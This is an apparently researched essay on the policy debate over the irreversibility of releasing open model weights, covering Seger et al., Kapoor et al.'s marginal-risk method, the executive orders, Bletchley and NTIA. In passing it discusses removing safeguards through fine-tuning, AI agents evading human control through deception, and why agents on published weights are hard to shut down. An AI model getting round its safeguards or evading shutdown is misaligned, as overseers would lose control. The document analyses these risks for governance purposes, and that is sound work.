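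| Faster progress | Finding new applications | Advancing the frontier, which takes money, data and computing that few groups have | Research APIs, plug-ins, downloads for vetted partners, large prizes for safety research |
| Distributed control | Letting more people develop and adapt models | Giving the public a say in how companies and governments manage AI | Citizens' assemblies, changes to company structure, regulation |

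*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposes a different kind of staged release from OpenAI's in 2019. OpenAI published the weights of each GPT-2 model in turn, whereas the paper proposes putting successively larger versions behind an API. If the developer has to add many safety measures between stages, it should probably not publish the weights afterwards, because users could remove those measures.

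Rewards for reporting faults have had modest results. An early OpenAI contest offered $20,000 in API credits for reports of problems with ChatGPT. It drew more than 1,500 entries, but they revealed few safety issues that OpenAI's own testers had not already found. It is not clear whether people with only API access can find the deeper problems.

Different kinds of safety research need different amounts of access. An API is enough to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Changing the model's behaviour requires fine-tuning it, and studying its internal workings requires the weights or something close to them. Seger and her co-authors thought that this last kind of research was not yet advanced enough to be practical on the largest models, and that many outside researchers lacked the computers to run them. These limits reduce the benefit of publishing the largest models, but they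 depend on the methods and hardware prices of 2023, which can change.

On distributed control, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* separates four aims that people often combine under the word "democratisation": wider participation in developing AI, using it, profiting from it and governing it. Publishing weights helps most with development and least with governance. It can also strengthen the company that publishes them, which can build the best outside improvements into its own products and hire programmers who already know its tools. But a company that keeps its model on a server and sells access keeps even more power.

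Almost all the alternatives to open-sourcing depend on somebody's continuing permission. A company can close a research API, refuse an awkward auditor or ignore a citizens' assembly. Seger and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that companies may choose friendly auditors, and they propose that a body representing many interests decide which researchers get access, though that body could also reverse its decisions.

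Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, which prevents other researchers from repeating earlier experiments. Published weights avoid this problem because nobody can take them back, so a scientist with a copy can repeat her experiments in ten years. Irreversibility is therefore part of both the benefit and the risk of releasing weights, and none of the proposed substitutes fully replaces it.

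### The five recommendations

Seger and her co-authors ended with recommendations for developers, standard-setting bodies and governments:

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain highly capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first. Publication may become safe as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including how others might modify the model.
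3. Developers should consider alternatives that provide some of the same benefits with less risk.
4. Developers, standard-setting bodies and open-source communities should together define detailed standards for releasing each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

The second recommendation follows most directly from irreversibility. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights should test more thoroughly than one that intends to host the model, because it cannot reverse the decision. The testers should be able to fine-tune the model, since its future users will be able to. Few developers seem to have taken this advice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing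 it before release with fine-tuning meant to make it harmful.

The fourth recommendation would apply different rules to different components of a model. An appendix lists what people can do with each component. Data-cleaning code, for example, mainly helps people who want to train their own model. A standard could allow the release of that code but restrict the combination of weights and architecture, which is enough to run or fine-tune the model.

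For the fifth, Seger and colleagues discuss liability law and regulation. Under liability law, courts could make a developer pay for harm that it should have foreseen or could have avoided with due care. Regulation could require a risk assessment or a licence in advance. They note that only regulation can enforce compliance before a developer publishes a model. This matters because a release cannot be undone, and damages compensate victims but leave the weights in circulation.

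Seger and colleagues' account of due care implies a stricter standard for open weights. They list ways for a developer to show due care, including maintaining its ability to limit harm after release. Publishing the weights gives up most of that ability, so a court that adopted their list might count publication itself against the developer. Courts might not go that far when a criminal caused the harm. To show that a company can be liable for what criminals do with its products, the paper cites a 1999 ruling against gun manufacturers in a New York federal court, but New York's highest court rejected that theory of liability in 2001.

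### Replies to the paper

*Propaganda or Science*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, examines every source that the paper cites on biological risk. It concludes that none provides good evidence for banning powerful open models, and calls the citations an "illusion of evidence". The best sources were statements by Anthropic, which rested on data that outsiders could not see. The others ultimately relied on a single experiment without a control group, so nobody could tell whether people using a chatbot did better than people using only a search engine.

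By 2 November, the criticism had reached another forum, where freedomandutility (2023) recommended it in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* and agreed in particular that policy papers were overconfident about the danger.

The critique is fair about 2023 models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Seger and colleagues had also quoted Anthropic's view that the effects were probably small at the time. But their conclusion was about later models, so experiments on 2023 models can neither refute nor support it. They asked developers to assess risks and be willing to withhold a model, and did not propose banning existing ones.

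A different objection is that the paper's factual claims are about models at some unspecified future date, while several of its recommendations call for work to begin at once. Preparing standards early is reasonable, since a developer cannot apply them to weights it has already published. But a licensing law that took effect before anyone had shown a danger would need stronger evidence than the paper offers.

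Kapoor and colleagues judged the paper's analysis of cyberattacks incomplete because it did not show how much open models add to the existing risk. They cautioned that an incomplete analysis can still be correct. The paper's list of misuses has a related weakness, because withholding weights would do much less against surveillance than against small-scale fraud. A government that wants to monitor its population can often build or buy what it needs.

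Seger and her co-authors also leave it unclear when "initially" would end. They say a withheld model could be published once resilience has grown and safety methods have improved, but they give no measure of either and no date for reviewing the decision. A company that sells access to the model has little reason to start that review itself.

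## Late 2023 onward: Governments take up the claim and critics ask what it proves

On 29 September 2023, the day Seger and her co-authors submitted their paper, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. They wanted Meta to stop publishing its models' weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". In the protesters' notice, which appeared in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the organiser, Holly Elmore, said that released weights "cannot be recalled even if it becomes clear the model is unsafe". She wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines or aircraft, so that it is safe before release. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces the opening paragraphs of IEEE Spectrum's report on the protest.

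Although the protest's slogan was about permanence, much of its case was about safeguards. Elmore wrote in her call for the protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* (2023), that Meta's models are not safe if anyone can remove the safety measures. She added that Meta had also published a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training, so users of that version had no safeguards to remove.

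Several people who shared Elmore's worries about AI disagreed with her wording. One commenter thought that current models were far less dangerous than AI safety researchers feared, and that the Llama releases so far would do more good than harm. He wanted the protest to target Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might be able to do. Otherwise, he warned, proposals made in five or ten years would be less credible because earlier claims had proved false. Others replied that the public would not notice the distinction, and that successful movements had often used vaguer messages.

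The irreversibility argument supports the commenter's version. Nobody could recall Llama 2, so a protest could affect only later releases. A campaign that waited until a published model was clearly dangerous would be too late for that model.

### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

A month later, on 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.6 deals with "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, general model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts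 to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

Section 4.6 of the order says that publishing the weights of such a model can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". Its only example of a risk is "the removal of safeguards within the model". The section required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for innovation and safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures. It could also cover "other implications", so people could raise the irreversibility of a release, though the section does not mention it.

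Ordering a study before making rules kept the government's legal options open, because Congress or an agency could still act once the report arrived. But developers went on publishing weights in the meantime, and a later rule could not recall the copies already in circulation. The government kept its choice only about models that nobody had published yet.

The British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to its summaries of the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concluded that an open model with dangerous capabilities is "impossible to withdraw" once released. The participants were particularly concerned about this because of possible misuse, but wanted an open discussion to balance the risks against benefits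 such as transparency and research.

Participants in the same roundtable expected future models to keep surprising people, partly because users can connect them to so many other systems that nobody can anticipate every combination before release. The summary therefore includes both parts of the frontier AI papers' reasoning, that people may discover a danger late and that they cannot then take the weights back. It does not recommend a rule about weights. Britain published the summaries as the summit's chair and not as government policy, so they show what participants from several countries were willing to have on record but are not binding.

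Other roundtables considered what would follow if models spread anyway. The group on developers' responsibilities thought that society might need more resilience "for a world in which proliferation of capable AI systems is the norm". The scientists' group wanted researchers to "add non-removable off switches" to AI systems. An off switch that worked on published weights would remove much of the problem, but it would have to survive people rewriting the program that runs the model and retraining the model itself, the same kinds of changes that can remove a model's refusals.

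Two papers that the UK government prepared for the summit support parts of the argument. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out practices for developers. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper*, notes that a provider controls access to a model it releases through an API. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that did not represent government policy, reported that researchers and users often find abilities that tests before deployment had missed. It also said that many different people could improve a trained model cheaply if they had easy access to it, because fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools need little computing.

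### Applying the claim to autonomous agents

The protesters' notice tied the danger of published weights to autonomous agents, AI systems that take long sequences of actions without a person approving each one. The British discussion paper explains that people build them with a scaffold, a program that prompts the model to plan how to reach a goal and then carry out the plan step by step, using tools such as a web browser. The scaffold does not change the model's weights. In 2023, agents built this way, such as AutoGPT, often got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps.

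A developer testing a model that year could therefore have correctly found that it was a poor agent. A much better scaffold written a year later might turn the same weights into a more capable agent. A company that hosts the model could respond by limiting the model's tools or the length of the tasks it accepts, but a company that had published the weights could not. This extends the worry about complementary technologies, but here the new technology may be just a short program that anyone can download. The weights still limit how good any scaffold can make the agent, so a weak model may never become a dangerous agent.

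An agent that runs on published weights is also harder to stop. If an agent relies on a hosted model, the host can refuse its requests without knowing where the rest of the program is running. With published weights, somebody has to find the computer and switch it off. A cloud company could do that for machines it owns, as O'Brien and his co-authors suggested for other misuse, but only after identifying the right customer.

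Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control thought that existing systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. They expected future models to need less prompting and to plan better. Biden's order counted the ability to evade human control as a reason to treat a model as dual-use, but section 4.6, which described the risks of publishing weights, did not single out this ability.

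### The case against tight control

The day after Biden signed the order, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, posted an open letter defending openness, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, according to New America's *Responsible Use* (2023). The letter eventually had more than 1,800 signatures. Signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to publish a copy of GPT-2 in 2019. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired a roundtable on the first day of the Bletchley summit, also signed.

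The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that unprepared developers can misuse them, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power, and said that open models can inform public debate.

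The letter's signatories did not discuss whether a release can be undone, which leaves a gap in their comparison of open and proprietary models. People can abuse both kinds, but the owner of a hosted model has the power to respond to the abuse afterwards. The letter is stronger as a warning about who would hold that power. The signatories also rejected a position that few of the people calling for caution held. Seger and her co-authors, for example, had proposed audits, API access for researchers and public oversight, and expected that even withheld models might become safe to publish. The signatories disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open models.

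In March 2024, during a Commerce Department public consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla also planned to dispute claims of what it called "unknown unknown" security risks, the kind for which permanence matters most.

In a December 2023 policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked policymakers to judge open models by their marginal risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". They listed competition, faster innovation and a wider distribution of power as benefits of open models.

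The brief also examined how proposed rules would affect open developers. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had followed their letter about LLaMA with a framework for AI legislation that included liability for developers, and several governments wanted developers to watermark machine-made content with a hidden signal that identifies it. A developer that has published its weights can hardly guarantee that its model will behave well or that the output will carry a watermark, because it cannot see or control what other people do with their copies. Strict rules of this kind might therefore stop open releases even if they don't mention them.

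O'Brien and his colleagues had started from the same lack of control and recommended that developers keep hold of their models. The Stanford brief instead treated it as a reason to be careful about imposing duties that open developers cannot meet. Neither conclusion follows from the lack of control alone. If the possible harm is small, the Stanford position is sensible, since such duties would do more harm than they prevent. If the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer's inability to meet a duty of care looks like a reason not to publish.

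### Marginal risk, step by step

In February 2024 many of the same researchers published the fullest version of this position. Kapoor and colleagues fully accept the factual claim, writing that "open release of model weights is irreversible" and listing the inability to rescind access as one of five properties that distinguish open models.

They do not think irreversibility alone justifies restrictions, because it is a property of every open release, including harmless ones. To identify dangerous releases, they propose a six-step method adapted from threat analysis in computer security. One of their two worked examples is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

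1. **Identify the threat.** The people responsible are usually individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. They alter images of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Measure the existing risk without open models.** People have long made such images with Photoshop. One Telegram bot that used older machine-learning methods produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
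3. **Examine the existing defences.** The software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely, so restricting it achieves little. Social media companies can limit the spread of the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates their removal across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** Over the previous two years people had used open image models to make vast numbers of these images. Someone can fine-tune a model on one particular person and share the result, after which people with no expertise can use it. Companies that host image generators can enforce limits, whereas users of open models easily get round them. Real victims had already suffered harm.
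5. **Assess how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Many of the models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Platforms can still crack down on models that someone has tuned for this purpose and on the images themselves. Legislators had proposed penalties, but offenders can use anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards in future models would not stop people from misusing the ones already released, and offenders could move to smaller platforms or the dark web.

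Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk here and that plausible defences seem hard. Irreversibility shapes the last two of the six steps, though it is not a step itself. The models are already public, so the remaining remedies target the images and the specially tuned versions.

This is good advice about models already released, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish the next image generator. Most of the evidence in step four exists because earlier developers published theirs. A developer could have predicted some of it, since people had misused Photoshop and the Telegram bot in the same way. But a standard that required demonstrated harm would have permitted the first release, and the finding would have come too late to apply to that model.

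By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in their other worked example, the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automatic tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They also doubted that a host would reliably catch such misuse, because a security team looking for flaws to repair makes much the same requests as a criminal. Defenders can use the models too, and usually have better access to their own systems.

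That judgement concerns the models of early 2024 and rests on openly stated assumptions, including that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models will not greatly change the balance. By July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, anyone relying on the 2024 result had reason to repeat the analysis. Although a published model does not change by itself, the risk it poses can change with the defences, tools and rival models around it. A new assessment of published weights can only guide decisions about other models, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still respond to what an assessment finds.

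Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. They found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cybersecurity, and argued that these six do not on their own show an increased risk.

The answer also depends on the baseline used in step four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters using existing tools do 100 units of damage a year, that a new hosted model would raise this to 104, and that publishing its weights would raise it to 110. The marginal risk of publishing is 10 compared with having no new model, but only 6 compared with hosting it. The developer's control would therefore prevent 6 units of damage that year, and fewer if users could easily get round the host's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues rightly insist that analysts check how good those safeguards are instead of assuming that a closed model is safe.

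### Who has to produce the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues want governments to consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty about a particular misuse and shown that its marginal risk is significant. Even then, the example they give is strengthening whatever attackers would target. They oppose heavy burdens on open developers unless the benefits justify the damage to open development, which in effect requires the people who want a restriction to produce the evidence for it.

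The scientists' roundtable at Bletchley took the opposite view, that "the burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI". Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is poor, as both groups said it was. In the earlier two-period example, a model had a one in ten chance of being harmful, publishing at once was worth 4, and waiting a period to learn the truth was worth 9. A regulator who restricts only models already shown to be harmful would allow publication and lose 5 on average. If the chance of harm were one in fifty, publishing at once would be worth 16.8 and waiting 9.8, so a regulator who demanded proof of safety would delay publication and lose 7 on average.

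Neither rule is right for every model. Irreversibility changes how much risk justifies caution, but someone still has to estimate how likely and how large the harm is, and the six steps are a reasonable way to begin. Researchers can gather some of the evidence before the weights are released, by running controlled experiments with volunteers and fine-tuning the model privately.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it offers no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and ignores what society loses when a developer does not publish. They also acknowledge that it covers only known risks, not "unknown unknowns". Irreversibility matters because of those unknown risks. A developer who knew every risk in advance would have no need to reverse a decision.

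Kapoor and colleagues could reply that unknown risks are always possible, so if they count against one release, they count against all of them. Crootof had made the same complaint about strict precaution in 2019. A workable answer is to limit the worry to what a model could plausibly do. A small model that writes clumsy text is much less likely to cause serious unforeseen harm than one that can already plan laboratory work. The definition in Biden's order was an attempt to distinguish such models by size and ability, though nobody in 2023 had reliable tests for the abilities it listed.

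### What withholding can cost

A cautious developer may also do lasting damage by withholding a model. If a few companies control the best models, they decide for everyone what those models will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the power of social media companies, and argue that open models let other people set different limits. They also worry about "monoculture", in which many products depend on the same model and fail together. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that exposed a huge number of computers at once.

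Market power may also be hard to undo. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training the Llama 2 models, which took 3.3 million hours of processor time, would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A small company that can download the models avoids that expense and can compete with the products it builds on them. If it has to rent access from a rival instead, it may never get started.

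This objection is serious, and the two-period example gives a rough idea of how large the loss from a monopoly would have to be to outweigh the benefit of not publishing. Waiting was worth 5 more than publishing at once, an advantage that would vanish if waiting carried a one in ten chance of entrenching a monopoly, with a loss to society of 50. Revocable hosting was worth 7 more than publishing, so at the same odds the loss would have to be 70. Those losses are large but not absurd if the technology becomes central to the economy.

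The best reply to the objection that withholding weights concentrates power is that a delay of several months is unlikely to entrench anybody. Publishing weights also reduces concentration less than its advocates sometimes suggest. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that open models are unlikely to weaken the market power of the companies that supply computing and specialised chips. Open developers usually lack the user feedback that helps hosted models improve, and nobody has measured most of the economic benefits of open models. Regulators can use competition law against markets that are already concentrated, although it's slow. The objection is much stronger against a general policy of permanently withholding every capable model, because the effects would accumulate over many years.

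Another reply to the irreversibility argument is that the benefits of a release are permanent too, and should be weighed against any lasting harm. For example, a hospital that has the weights can keep using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt.

The benefits should count, and the calculation already includes them. In the example, publishing a safe model brings benefits in both periods. Although benefits and harms are equally permanent after release, a developer that waits loses only the first period's benefits, because it can still publish afterwards. A developer that has already published a harmful model cannot prevent the second period's harm.

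The objection is stronger against hosting that never leads to publication. Suppose the host may retire a safe model after the first period because it no longer makes money. Hosting is then worth 2 + 9 × (1 − r), where r is the chance of retirement, and it falls to 4, the value of publishing at once, when r is about 78%. Companies regularly retire hosted models but usually offer a newer one, so most customers lose less than this assumes, though a researcher who needs the old model loses its full value. A developer could answer much of this objection by promising to publish a model's weights when it stops hosting the model, provided that nothing alarming has turned up by then.

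### Official positions since 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study Biden had ordered, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In the overview, NTIA writes that open weights spread control beyond a few large developers and let people use models without sending their data to another company. It lists deliberate misuse, failures of oversight and unclear accountability among the possible harms.

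The main recommendation closely follows the marginal-risk approach. NTIA found "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" of such models to conclude that the government should restrict their weights. It recommended that the government improve its ability to monitor them and collect better evidence, and it left open restricting "certain future classes of model weights" if the risks came to sufficiently outweigh the benefits.

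NTIA's plan resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, applied to a whole industry. Each generation of published models provides evidence about the next, and the government can step in before a more dangerous one appears. The plan relies on danger growing gradually and earlier models giving some warning of it, so it fails if the first sign of a severe new ability is a published model that already has it. OpenAI could decide the size and timing of each step, but NTIA controlled neither, because American and foreign developers chose what to publish and when.

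President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation cancelled the instruction behind the study, and the new administration did not want to restrict the release of weights anyway. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. By then the main official argument had moved from safety to competition with China, whose laboratories were publishing many of the strongest open models.

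In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which focuses on the cyber risks of advanced AI. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to their models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that does not require licensing or approval.

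Early access would be especially useful for open weights. During those 30 days a power company could repair flaws that the model finds, and officials could ask the developer to hold back the weights. Asking after release can still help if the developer hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights. Without a licensing power, though, the government can only ask, and if the developer ignores the warning and publishes, neither of them can undo the release.

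The European Union has gone further towards binding rules, but it too favours open models, which its AI Act partly exempts from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so the law depends on how dangerous a model might be as well as on how its developer shares it.

There is now little official dispute that released weights cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recognises that open-weight models benefit research and people with few resources. It also lists among their distinct challenges that they cannot be recalled, that their safeguards can be removed, and that nobody monitors their use. The report assesses evidence for policymakers but does not recommend what to do about open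 weights.

Disagreement continues over what should follow. *Beyond the Binary*, published the same month, proposes tiers of openness, with each decision based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk" rather than ideology or precedent. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. This puts the burden of proof back on the developer, at least for the most capable models, whereas NTIA had put it on those who wanted restrictions. The tiers would require tests that can demonstrate safety, and it is unclear whether such tests exist.

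Meta has meanwhile kept publishing weights, launching new open-weight models on 10 August 2026. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg used the launch to criticise American "restrictions" that he said benefit foreign laboratories. This is the old objection about replication, applied to countries instead of research groups. If Chinese developers publish equally capable models, an American company that withholds its own protects few people and loses customers. But the release of Chinese weights would be just as permanent, so where a model is dangerous, the objection supports an agreement between governments on what nobody should publish.
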